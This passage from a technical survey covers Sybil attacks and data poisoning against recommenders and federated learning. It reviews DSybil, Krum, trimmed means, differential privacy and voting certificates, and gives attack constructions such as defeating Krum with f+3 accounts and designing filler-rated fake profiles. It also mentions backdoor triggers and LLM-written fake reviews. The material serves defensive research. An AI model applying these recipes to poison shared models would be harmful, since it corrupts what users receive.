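where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose that five guides cover 60% of the good items, half of all items are good, and up to 30,720 honest users vote on one item. With a million Sybil identities per item, the bound is about 730 bad recommendations. With ten billion, it is 1,200. Yu, Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order D · log M in the worst case.

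The bound is only useful if D is small. Yu, Shi and colleagues examined a year of votes on Digg, a site where users voted for news stories, with about 497,000 users and 36,000 stories. They assumed that 1% of users shared Alice's taste, and chose that 1% at random because the data didn't show who shared whose taste. Fewer than five of these users were enough to cover 60% of the stories, because a few people voted on a very large number of stories. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240. But people who really share a taste may all vote on the same stories, in which case it would take more of them to cover the rest.

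Using these votes, they calculated that about 12% of the stories Alice read would be bad under the worst possible attack, even with ten billion Sybil votes on each story and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to about 4% if Alice had used DSybil for a month before the attack began, and was 1.3% without any attack.

### Why DSybil doesn't contradict the lower bound

Resnick and Sami proved that no useful recommender can withstand unlimited Sybil identities, yet DSybil appears to. Both can be true partly because the number of Sybil identities in DSybil is unlimited only in total over time. At any moment, at most M Sybil identities may vote on the same item, and the bound on the number of bad recommendations Alice receives grows without limit as M grows.

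DSybil therefore needs some way to limit M. Yu, Shi and colleagues suggest making every voter solve a one-minute computational puzzle each week once an item has more than, say, a billion votes. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to cast ten billion votes on one story. The advantage Douceur found for attackers with powerful computers matters much less here, because multiplying M by a thousand adds only ten to the logarithm.

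The two results also make different assumptions about honest voters. Resnick and Sami assume nothing about how many honest raters there are, and their lower bound concerns the worst case. DSybil's guarantee is useful only if a few honest people share Alice's taste, rarely vote for anything she dislikes, and vote often enough to cover most of the good items.

Finally, the two systems measure loss differently. An (n, c)-robust recommender has to keep the damage below c however large n is, so the logarithm appears as information lost from honest raters. DSybil counts all the bad items that Alice tries, including those she tries while it is still learning whom to trust, and lets this number grow with log M. In both systems, an honest newcomer looks like a fake account until there is enough evidence, and both need about one more doubling of trust each time the number of fake accounts doubles.

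DSybil's bound is still impressive for the cases it covers. But it requires clear verdicts of good or bad, and Yu, Shi and colleagues note that it can't yet handle the five-star ratings used by sites such as Netflix and Amazon.

### Why somebody has to be the judge

The Influence Limiter and DSybil both measure accounts against one user's verdicts, which an attacker can't forge. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, explain why a system needs a fixed reference point like this. They consider rules that calculate everyone's reputation from a network of who trusts whom. A rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of the network and ignores which member is which. They prove that no symmetric rule can be Sybil-proof unless it gives everyone the same reputation.

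The proof assumes that Bob has a higher reputation than the attacker. The attacker creates a Sybil copy of every member, including Bob, and links the copies to one another in the same way as the originals. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric rule depends only on the pattern of links, so it must give Bob and his copy, which the attacker controls, the same reputation. The attack works without any real person trusting a Sybil, so the limit on attack edges that SybilGuard relied on doesn't prevent it.

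A rule can avoid this by measuring reputation from the point of view of a particular member, because the copied half has no links to that member. SumUp and Iolaus use their collectors in this role. If the operator of a shared model chose trusted accounts for the role, an attacker who took them over could decide which other accounts gained influence.

### Christiano's protocol

The systems above learn whom to trust by seeing the same accounts give advice repeatedly. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers communities where this rarely happens. In each round, two of N users get the chance to trade, do each other a favour, or interact in some other way, and either may refuse. Each can gain or lose up to ρ from the interaction. The system has to decide whether they should interact, even if they have never met and are connected only through a long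 chain of acquaintances.

In Christiano's protocol, a central planner keeps a probability for each pair of users that it will tell them to interact, initially set to 1. After each interaction, the users report their payoffs and a learning algorithm adjusts the probabilities, gradually separating groups whose interactions go badly. Newcomers don't have to earn trust first, but dishonest users harm honest ones until the planner separates them.

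The guarantee compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have received if they had known one another from the start and interacted only among themselves. After T rounds, the shortfall is at most on the order of

ρ · (N · T²)^(1/3)

If there are k rounds per user, so that T = kN, this equals ρ · N · k^(2/3). Each additional dishonest user can add up to about ρ · k^(2/3) to the honest users' total loss. For k = 1,000, this is about 100ρ, ignoring constant factors. Christiano also proves that no protocol can reduce this loss below the order of ρ · √k, or about 32ρ in this example, because it takes that much experience to identify a dishonest user statistically. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so people with incompatible tastes can each benefit.

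The protocol assumes verifiable identities, meaning only that nobody can speak in another user's name. One person can still have many identities, and the damage from an attack rises in proportion to their number. If half of all users are honest, the average honest user loses about 200ρ over the same period. If an attacker adds enough Sybil identities to cut the honest share to a tenth, that loss rises to about 1,000ρ. DSybil's logarithmic bound is much better, but Christiano notes that such systems need useful feedback from the same source across many decisions.

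Christiano acknowledges that the bounds aren't tight enough to discourage an attacker from creating many Sybil identities, and that the protocol is far from practical. The protocol also assumes that each report arrives before the next interaction begins, whereas on a large platform an attacker could cheat many people at once. To discourage Sybil identities, Christiano suggests that new users pay a deposit of at least ρ before each interaction with an established user, and perhaps get it back if the interaction goes well. Attackers could then recover their money only by becoming useful members of the community, but honest newcomers would once again have to pay to be trusted.

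## Guarantees that hold only up to a stated number of attackers

Most methods for protecting a shared model combine contributions in a way that tolerates a certain number of attackers, without trying to learn which accounts deserve trust. Let f be the number of attackers the designer allows for, and let k be, as before, the number of accounts that act together. If one person can open accounts freely, nothing keeps k below f. Some guarantees weaken gradually as k grows, while others fail completely soon after k passes f.

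### Clipped averages and the square root of m

Clipping's guarantee holds for any number of attackers. If each of m accounts can contribute at most C before averaging, a coalition of k accounts can contribute at most kC/m to the mean, so doubling k doubles its maximum influence. Whether a given k is dangerous depends on how strongly honest accounts push the other way, and they may hardly push at all where they have no common view.

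A simple illustration shows how few accounts may be enough. Suppose that m honest accounts each send an update of length 1, and that the directions of these updates are unrelated. The squared length of their sum has two parts. One is the sum of the m squared lengths, which is m. The other has a term for every pair of accounts, positive if the two updates point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. For unrelated updates these terms average zero, so the sum has a length of about √m and the mean a length of about

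√m / m = 1/√m

If k of m accounts all send the same update of length 1, together they add k/m to the mean. When k = √m, this is about as much as all the honest accounts contribute together. With m = 10,000, that takes 100 accounts, which contribute 0.01. With a million accounts, it takes 1,000, or 0.1% of the total.

If 10,000 people vote up or down at random, the difference between the two sides is typically about 100 votes. An attacker who adds 100 votes to one side makes that side win about 84% of the time.

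This calculation assumes that honest accounts act independently and share no preference along the attacker's direction. If they lean against the attacker by 0.1 on average, the coalition needs about 1,000 accounts out of 10,000 to cancel them, and √m hardly matters. The calculation also covers only one round of averaging. Over 100 rounds, the coalition's pushes add up to 100 times a single push, but honest updates that are unrelated from round to round add up to only about ten times the length of a single round's update. Ten aligned accounts in each round would then match the honest ones, unless honest users pushed back against the change.

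A better way of combining contributions doesn't remove the effect. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, consider m machines with n data points each, where attackers control a share α of the machines. They show that for a common class of learning problems, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

(1/√n) · (α + 1/√m)

The 1/√m term comes from randomness in the honest data, and the α term comes from the attackers. Since α = k/m, the two terms are equal when k = √m. With more than √m attackers, most of the unavoidable error comes from them rather than from chance.

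### Medians and trimmed means

Without clipping, a single account can set a mean to any value. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for any weighted sum, if the attacker knows what the others have sent. For example, if nine accounts send 1, a tenth can make the mean −5 by sending −59. Researchers call participants who may send anything "Byzantine", a term from the study of unreliable computer networks.

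Yin and colleagues analyse two alternatives to the mean, each applied to every model parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values, a fraction β from each end, and averages the rest.

Suppose a system takes the median of 11 values, and all the honest values lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If five accounts send −100, the median is the smallest honest value, which is still at least 0.8. If a sixth does the same, the median is −100. The median therefore gives strong protection when attackers control fewer than half of the accounts, and none when they control half or more. The theorem of Yin and colleagues requires a somewhat larger honest majority. The extra margin depends on the number of machines, the number of parameters and the shape of the noise in the data.

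A trimmed mean can fail with far fewer attackers, because the designer must choose in advance the fraction β to discard from each end. With 10,000 accounts and β = 5%, the system discards the 500 highest and 500 lowest values. If 501 accounts send enormous positive values, one remains, and it can move the mean any distance unless the system also clips values. A β close to one half would tolerate more attackers but also discard most of the honest values, and Yin and colleagues note that too large a β may reduce accuracy.

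The median and the trimmed mean both worked well in a small test within these limits. Yin and colleagues divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset among 40 machines. On 5% of the machines, they replaced each label with nine minus that label, so that a 0 became a 9. This reduced a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% when the system used a mean. Accuracy was 87.2% with a median and 86.9% with a trimmed mean.

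However, the proofs assume that every honest machine draws its data from the same source, whereas people use their phones differently. The proofs also need assumptions about how rare extreme values are in each parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that, under a weaker assumption, the error of the two methods can be √d times that of the best possible methods, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000.

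The median is also weak when honest users disagree. It stays within the range of the honest values, but if honest votes are evenly split between +1 and −1, that range includes both extremes. In the vote described above, 100 accounts would usually decide whether the median was +1 or −1, although they could move the mean by only about 0.01.

### How Krum works and fails

Blanchard and colleagues propose a different rule, Krum, which compares whole updates instead of single parameters. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the m − f − 2 closest other updates. It then uses only the update with the lowest total.

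Krum's defence depends on leaving some distances out of each update's total. If the server added up the distances to all the other updates, attackers could send several updates far from the honest ones to shift the centre of the whole set towards their own. They could then place one more update at this new centre, where it would have the lowest total.

Krum adds up each update's squared distances to the others, leaving out the f + 1 farthest, and selects the update with the lowest total. If there are at most f attackers, at least one of the f + 1 updates left out is honest. Any attacker's update included in an honest update's total is therefore no farther away than some honest update. This limits the totals of honest updates, and an attacker's update can be selected only if its total is no higher than theirs.

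The condition on the number of attackers is

2f + 2 < m

so f can be at most 48 with 100 accounts, or 4,998 with 10,000.

The protection fails soon after the real number of attackers exceeds f. Suppose the designer sets f = 10 for 100 accounts, but there are 13 attackers. Twelve send the same update, very far from the honest ones, and the thirteenth sends one that lies a hundredth of the way from the honest updates to the distant ones. Each honest update's total leaves out only the 11 farthest updates, so it includes the distance to one of the distant twelve. The thirteenth attacker's total also includes one of these distances, but a slightly shorter one. This reduces the total by more than the short distances to the honest updates add, so the thirteenth update has the lowest total and is selected. If the system doesn't clip updates, the attackers can increase all these distances without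 limit, and the selected update can be arbitrarily bad. The same construction works for any f with f + 3 attackers.

Krum's proof also requires honest updates to agree closely. Each update is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the model should change. The proof holds only if all the honest estimates come from the same distribution and the true gradient is longer than the typical error of one estimate multiplied by a factor that rises with f, the number of attackers. For 100 accounts, Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives a factor of about 21 at f = 10, 69 at f = 33 and 346 at f = 48.

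An honest participant can reduce the error by using more data for each update, but cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. The gradient also shrinks as the model approaches a good solution, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can then exploit the noise in honest updates to influence the choice.

### The 33% limit for Multi-Krum

Krum uses only one update, so it discards most of the honest contributions. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the best updates. Fung and colleagues, who compared Multi-Krum with their own defence, FoolsGold, write that Multi-Krum in theory withstands attackers only up to 33% of participants. This is well below Krum's limit, which *Brief Announcement*, by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, describes as approaching half.

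The 2017 paper by Blanchard and colleagues does contain a stricter condition for a version that averages q updates. The server selects one update with Krum, removes it from the list and repeats this until it has q. The proof requires

2f + 2 < m − q

If q = f, this condition becomes 3f + 2 < m, which limits attackers to just under a third. But Fung and colleagues removed f updates and averaged the rest, so q was m − f. The condition then becomes f + 2 < 0, which is impossible, so this theorem gives no guarantee for their setting at any number of attackers. They also ranked all the updates once instead of repeating the selection, and Blanchard and colleagues had left open whether that method is resilient.

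Later proofs allow nearly half of the participants to be attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves a form of resilience for a slightly adapted Multi-Krum whenever f < m/2, with q as large as m − f. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove a related result under the same condition and describe it as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

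Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's worst-case error as the squared distance between its output and the mean of the honest updates, divided by the variance of those updates (their average squared distance from their own mean). They show that this ratio is at least f/(m − 2f) for any rule, and they give an upper limit for Multi-Krum. The table applies their formulas to 100 accounts, with Multi-Krum averaging m − f updates.

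| Attackers allowed for (f) | Lowest possible worst-case error for any rule | Proven upper limit for Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 9.5 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 49 | 24.5 | 149 |

The guarantee weakens steadily as the attacker's share of accounts grows, with no sudden change at one third, and disappears at one half. No rule can help at that point, because an attacker with half the accounts can send updates that agree with one another as well as the honest ones do, and the server can't tell which half to follow.

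The 33% figure may still reasonably describe the FoolsGold experiments, where Multi-Krum failed above that share. Each honest participant held images of only one digit, so honest updates differed widely, and a bound stated as a multiple of their variance allows large errors. Fung and colleagues also set f to the true number of Sybil identities, which they call unrealistic, since a real operator wouldn't know it.

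### Differential privacy and groups of accounts

User-level differential privacy covers everything that one user has contributed, such as all the sentences typed on a phone, and not just a single sentence. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one user's data. A randomised training method is ε-differentially private at the user level if, for every set S of possible models,

P(the method produces a model in S from D) ≤ e^ε · P(it produces one from D′)

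The operator usually applies this definition to accounts. To find out what it implies for k accounts, start with the dataset that contains none of the attacker's data and add the k accounts one at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so after k steps the factor is at most

e^ε · e^ε · … · e^ε = e^(kε)

This result, called group privacy, is the source of the factor of about 22,000 for ten accounts at ε = 1.

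Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of learning some false claim without the attacker. With ε = 1, one account can raise this chance to at most 2.7 in 100,000, and ten accounts can raise it to at most 22%. For 12 accounts the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer sets any limit. To hold 500 accounts to the same factor of 2.7 as one account, the operator would have to reduce ε to 0.002, which requires much more noise or many more honest users.

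Most practical systems use a weaker definition that adds a small allowance for failure, δ, to the right-hand side. Repeating the same argument multiplies δ by

(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the allowance for ten accounts is about 1.3%. For 15 accounts it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of any outcome.

These are limits on what an attacker could achieve, and real attacks may do much worse. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, study an attacker who knows the entire training set and the training method but can't predict the random noise. The attacker may add, delete or change up to k training items. Ma and colleagues measure the attacker's remaining distance from a goal by a cost J, for example the squared difference between the trained model and the one the attacker wants, averaged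 over the noise. They prove that

J after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) · J before poisoning

with the same step-by-step argument. To divide the cost by τ, the attacker has to change at least (1/ε) · ln τ items. With ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 items, and dividing it by ten takes at least 24. With ε = 1, the minimum falls to one item and three items. Under pure ε-differential privacy the attacker can never reduce the cost to zero, but this may be possible with the allowance δ.

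The theorem of Ma and colleagues is stated in terms of training items, but it would apply to accounts if the training method were private at the user level. In their experiments, attacks succeeded once the attacker could change enough items, but the private methods resisted better than the theorem guarantees. Ma and colleagues leave the reason for this gap to future work. An operator can therefore conclude from e^(kε) only that the privacy guarantee no longer rules out ten accounts planting a claim, not that they could plant one.

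### Certificates from voting

The guarantees described so far limit changes to a model's parameters or to the probabilities of different models. A poisoning certificate instead guarantees that a given input would have received the same label even if up to a stated number of contributions had been malicious.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such certificates by training many classifiers on separate data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) sets out the procedure:

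1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of several groups, using only the content of the example.
2. The system trains one classifier on each group.
3. For a new input, every classifier votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins.

A poisoned example can affect only the group it belongs to, so k of them can change at most k votes. Each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote 700 to 300 that an image shows a 7 rather than a 1. If an attacker changes 199 votes, 7 still wins by 501 to 499, so 199 poisoned examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain.

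Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Using more groups makes the attacker change more votes, but each classifier then learns from less data, which matters more for a difficult task.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example in several classifiers in a structured way, and obtains stronger certificates. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such certificates also cover backdoors, where the attacker teaches the model to respond to a hidden pattern and then adds that pattern to an input. This holds only if the pattern wouldn't work without the poisoned training data.

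These certificates count training examples, and one account may supply many. An account that contributes 600 images could reach 600 groups, which is more than the allowance of 500 on MNIST. The solution is to assign whole accounts to groups, rather than individual examples. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for federated learning. It trains a separate model for each group of accounts and lets the models vote, so the guarantee holds up to a stated number of malicious accounts.

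Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, had earlier used overlapping random samples. Each model learns from s accounts drawn at random from all m. If k accounts are malicious, the share of possible samples that contain at least one of them is

q = 1 − C(m − k, s)/C(m, s)

where C(m, s) is the number of ways to choose s accounts from m. In the worst case, every model trained on such a sample switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses q and the runner-up gains q, so the answer is safe if the winner's lead is greater than 2q.

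Cao, Jia and Gong tested this on MNIST with 1,000 accounts and 500 models, each trained on ten accounts. With 20 malicious accounts, q is about 18%, so a label needs a lead of about 37 percentage points. They could certify the correct label for 88% of the test images, whatever the 20 accounts did.

The same formula limits how many malicious accounts these certificates can cover. Even if all the models agree, the lead can't exceed 100 percentage points, so q has to be below 50%. With 1,000 accounts and samples of ten, this allows at most 66 malicious accounts. If an attacker controls 67, or 6.7% of the total, no image is certified. If each model learned from only one account, the limit would rise to 499, but few accounts hold enough data to train a useful model alone.

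An attack that exceeds the limit may still fail. Cao, Jia and Gong prove that no higher limit can be guaranteed without any assumption about how the individual models learn, because some learning method would fail with one more malicious account. A particular method may withstand more malicious accounts, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

Voting works naturally for choosing from a fixed list of labels, such as spam or not spam. A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so its operator would first have to decide which answers count as the same vote. Training 500 separate models is also far more practical for small classifiers than for large language models.

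## Experiments on recommender systems

Since the early 2000s, researchers have added fake accounts to copies of real rating data and measured how much the recommendations changed. A few dozen fake accounts among thousands often had a large effect, because many recommenders give more weight to people who resemble the user they are serving instead of weighting everyone equally. An attacker can therefore gain influence by imitating the people who resemble that user.

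### How a fake profile works

A profile is the set of ratings that one account has given. In a fake profile, the attacker gives the target item the highest possible rating to promote it or the lowest to demote it. The attacker also rates other items, called filler items, to make the account look like it belongs to a real person with ordinary tastes.

The classic "user-user" method shows why the filler matters. To predict what Alice will think of a film, it finds her neighbours, the people who have rated that film and whose other ratings are most like hers. It calculates how far each neighbour's rating of the film is above or below that neighbour's average rating, then adds the weighted average of these differences to Alice's own average.

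Suppose Alice's average rating is 3.6 stars and she has 20 equally weighted neighbours, who all rated the film one star below their own averages. The method predicts that she would give it 2.6 stars. Now suppose ten fake accounts resemble Alice closely enough to displace ten of her neighbours. These accounts also average 3.6 stars, but they gave this film five. The average difference becomes (10 × (−1) + 10 × 1.4)/20 = 0.2, and the prediction rises to 3.8 stars.

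The most that k accounts can shift a mean is still kC/m, but here m is the number of neighbours, 20, rather than the number of accounts on the site, which is in the thousands.

### Early tests on film ratings

O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre published one of the first such attacks in 2002. They measured success by whether fake profiles could move predictions for a target item to the top or bottom of the scale. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Lam and Riedl built on that group's work, using data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their own research group ran. The data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users.

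Lam and Riedl added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts to promote or attack 22 target films. They compared two ways of choosing the filler ratings. "RandomBots" drew every rating from the same distribution, centred on the site's overall average of 3.6 stars. "AverageBots" centred each rating on that film's average, which many sites publish. They also tested a second recommendation method, "item-item", which predicts Alice's rating of a film from her ratings of similar films.

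The table shows how far the predictions for the target films rose, in stars, when the fake accounts promoted them.

| Fake accounts | Share of all accounts | User-user, RandomBots | User-user, AverageBots | Item-item, RandomBots | Item-item, AverageBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33% | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.67% | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

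Twenty-five fake accounts created using only each film's average rating raised the user-user method's predictions by a full star. Using 100 accounts raised them only slightly more.

The effect on recommendations was larger still. Lam and Riedl measured it in each user's top 40 films, because half of all searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 results. Before the attack, an average of 0.57 of the 22 target films appeared in a user's top 40. With 100 AverageBots, the average rose to about 11.5, but it stayed below one under the item-item method.

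Films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the top 40 under the user-user method. If only eight real people have rated a film, Alice can have at most eight real neighbours for it, and 25 fake accounts can outnumber them. New films start with few ratings, and their producers have the most to gain from promoting them.

The 100 fake accounts in this attack made up 1.3% of accounts but supplied about a quarter of all ratings, because each rated every film on the site, while a real user had rated 134 on average. With a cap of 134 ratings per account, the attacker would have needed about 2,500 accounts to supply as many ratings. The cap would also have reduced each fake account's influence, because the system gave less weight to neighbours who had rated few of the same films as Alice. But an attacker can respond by using popular films as filler, because many real users have also rated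 them.

Lam and Riedl recommended the item-item method as the more resistant of the two, but in 2007 Mobasher, Burke and colleagues showed that some attack designs work well against item-item methods too.

A successful attack may also lead honest users to submit skewed ratings, which the site would then learn from. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards the predictions a site showed them, even when the researchers had manipulated those predictions.

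### Why some methods are harder to distort

Yan and Van Roy explain part of the difference between methods in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009). If fake profiles lead a robust recommender to predict a user's ratings badly, it should rely on those profiles less the next time. Yan and Van Roy prove that a class of methods they call linear does this, and that nearest-neighbour methods such as user-user do not always do so.

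A linear method learns a set of probabilities for what a user might like. From honest and fake profiles together, it learns a weighted average of what it would learn from each group alone, with weights equal to their shares of the accounts. If 10% of accounts are fake, the odds that Alice belongs to the fake group start at 1 to 9. If each of her ratings is twice as likely under the honest group's probabilities as under the fake group's, the odds halve with every rating and reach 1 to 288 after five.

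Let r be the share of fake accounts and n the number of items that Alice has rated. Yan and Van Roy prove that

distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1/(1 − r))

where the distortion is the average difference between the predictions with and without the fake accounts, in a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reason is that honest profiles keep a weight of at least 1 − r in the mixture, so the combined probability of any series of ratings is at least 1 − r times its honest probability. This limits the total distortion over all n ratings to ln(1/(1 − r)), and dividing by n gives the average.

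On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the typical shift in a prediction is then at most

√((1/(2n)) · ln(1/(1 − r)))

With 10% fake accounts, the limit falls to 0.05 after about 21 ratings, so a system that correctly predicts likes and dislikes 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time. Reaching the same limit takes 139 ratings if half the accounts are fake, and 921 if 99% are. The number of ratings needed grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts the attacker has, as it does for the Influence Limiter and DSybil, but few people rate 921 items.

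The bound covers the average over everything Alice rates and gives little protection to any single product. An attacker could concentrate the damage on one product by making fake profiles agree with honest ones on everything else. With 10% fake accounts, the bound would still allow a shift of about 0.23 in one prediction.

For nearest-neighbour methods, Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which the distortion never shrinks. All honest users like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones, but each has rated only some of the pairs. For every honest profile, the attacker makes a copy that keeps the honest ratings and fills every gap with the wrong ones. The copies match Alice as well as the honest profiles do, however many products she rates. When the method predicts her opinion of the next odd-numbered product, one third of her neighbours are copies with the wrong rating,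 so it predicts 2/3 instead of 1. The typical shift over all products stays at about 0.24. For a linear method with the same share of fake accounts, the distortion is at most 0.06 after 100 ratings.

Yan and Van Roy also tested three methods on Netflix ratings. They treated 4,000 users as honest and added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. Each fake profile gave top ratings to half of the 500 films and imitated real users' ratings of the rest. A linear method and a closely related one stayed within the bound at every attack size, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it. The two robust methods did not sacrifice accuracy. Even without an attack, the nearest-neighbour method was the least accurate of the three for users with many ratings. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system, which Yan and Van Roy had not tried to match.

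### Detecting fake profiles

An operator can also try to find fake profiles and remove them. Lam and Riedl point out that their own bots would be easy to catch, since hardly anyone rates 3,404 films. They left open whether an operator could have detected the attack from the average error of the recommender's predictions, the usual measure of its performance. The attack targeted only 22 films out of thousands, and the error rose by at most 0.023 stars, but some of the increases were comparable to differences that researchers often treat as significant when they compare algorithms. A long-standing user had told Lam and Riedl that people were shilling new films on MovieLens. They looked hard for signs of this and found none, although more careful attackers might not have left any.

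*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) describes two established approaches to detecting attacks. One trains a classifier on examples of genuine and fake profiles, and the other looks for an unusual spread of ratings on the target item. Shams and Leith's own method is for recommenders that use matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The method looks for suspicious shifts in an item's list and needs no labelled examples.

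Detectors that look for unusual profiles give attackers a reason to make fake profiles look ordinary. The fake profiles in Yan and Van Roy's test already left as many films unrated as real users did. A 2025 podcast summary, Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, describes detectors that look for groups of accounts whose ratings agree too closely. According to the summary, attackers now use large language models to write fake reviews that seem more authentic. Such reviews may fool a reader or a text filter, but they don't hide that the same accounts all praised the same product.

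### A simulation of newer recommenders

Most of these experiments changed the data once and then measured the predictions. On a real site, a promoted item attracts clicks from real people, and the system learns from those clicks. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) simulate this loop in *CoSimRec*. Their main tests used data on news, films and music, with 200 simulated users, 1,000 items and 30 rounds of recommendation. They measured the share of places in ordinary users' top-ten lists that went to the 40 items the coordinated accounts promoted, and subtracted the share those items would have had anyway.

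The attack gained nothing when the recommender chose items at random. When the recommender favoured popular items, the promoted items gained 47 percentage points on the music data, 14 on the film data and 3 on the news data. Li and colleagues suggest that music is more vulnerable because people play the same artists repeatedly, whereas news stories soon go out of date, but they didn't test this.

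They also tested LightGCN, a newer method that links users and items in a network and learns from the connections. Influencing it took many more fake accounts. Each fake account promoted one of nine films and used popular films as filler. With up to 15% fake accounts, the target film gained essentially no places in ordinary users' lists. The gain was no more than about 0.2 percentage points at 20%, but jumped to about 3.5 at 25%. Fake profiles without filler gained the target film almost nothing at any attack size, because they didn't connect it to real users' tastes.

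An experiment on a smaller set of film ratings shows that an attack can progress without visible effect. With 5% fake profiles, the target film climbed about 1,250 places in the rankings but didn't enter anyone's top 20. With 10%, it reached the top 20 for about 5% of users, and with 20%, it did so for 97%. An operator who watches only users' lists might not notice the attack until it is close to succeeding.

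These thresholds don't transfer to real platforms. The LightGCN tests used a few films, one kind of filler and only five repetitions. Li and colleagues chose the rules that the simulated users followed, and they didn't increase the number of coordinated accounts when they added more ordinary users.

Li and colleagues also tested changes to the ranking that might reduce the attack's effect. Making the lists more varied didn't help on average, and sometimes left more room for the promoted items. Penalising items that many accounts promoted at the same time reduced the effect in all six settings, but the simulation assumed that the operator could measure this coordination without error.

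### When users' complaints set a safety limit

Feedback can also control how strictly a platform filters its recommendations. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) proposes a recommender that uses a "Not Interested" button to guarantee a limit on unwanted content. In the paper's data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, about 29% of users had given negative feedback at least once in a month. Even among these users, more than 95% flagged fewer than one in 100 of the videos they watched.

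The system estimates how likely each user is to flag each video and removes videos above a certain level of risk. It fills the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and not flagged. To decide how strict the filter should be, it takes past data from Q users and calculates what share of their recommended videos they would have flagged at each setting. It then chooses the mildest setting for which

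Q/(Q + 1) · (average share flagged) + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit that the platform has promised. The second term allows for the worst possible result from one new user. If new users resemble the past ones, the expected share of unwanted videos in their recommendations is at most α.

Since one setting applies to everyone, people who flag a lot can make the filter stricter for all. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, study what happens when K of the Q users do this on purpose. If these users flag an average share s of their recommendations, the expected share of unwanted videos for everyone else is at most

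α − K/(Q + 1) · s

or zero if this is negative. The attackers use up part of the allowance, and the filter has to make up for it by removing more of what other people see.

Suppose honest users would flag 0.4% of their videos without a filter, and the platform promises to reduce this to 0.3%. If 40 of 4,000 users coordinate and flag 10% of what they see, they add about 0.1 percentage points to the average. The filter must then cut the share of videos that honest users flag by twice as much as intended, to 0.2%.

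Each attacker can contribute at most 1/Q to the average, as a per-account limit requires. But honest users flag so little that a small coalition of attackers can supply much of the total.

The stricter filter does protect people from unwanted videos, but at the cost of videos they would have liked. De Toni and colleagues tested this on the Kuaishou data with coalitions of 0.1% to 1% of users, or about 4 to 40 people, who flagged between 0.1% and 10% of what they saw. They compared five ways of choosing what to flag:

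- the videos that the system considered least likely to be unwanted, which the filter removes last;
- the videos with the most likes;
- the videos that the recommender ranked highest;
- all videos with a certain tag;
- videos chosen at random.

Flagging the lowest-risk videos did the most harm. Using this strategy, 40 users who flagged at most 1% of their videos reduced the quality of other people's rankings, measured by nDCG, by up to 20%. nDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant videos appear near the top. Based on De Toni and colleagues' formula, the 20% appears to be a fall of 0.2 on this scale rather than a fall of one fifth. When the 40 users flagged 10% of their videos, up to 80% of other people's recommendations were videos those people had already seen.

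This is a worst case, because the attackers would need to know the system's hidden risk scores, though De Toni and colleagues suggest that a determined group might be able to estimate them. Strategies that need only public information were much weaker. When 0.2% of users flagged 10% of their videos, choosing the lowest-risk videos reduced nDCG by about 0.10, while choosing the most-liked ones reduced it by about 0.02. Groups that flagged less than 1% of their videos did little harm unless they knew the risk scores.

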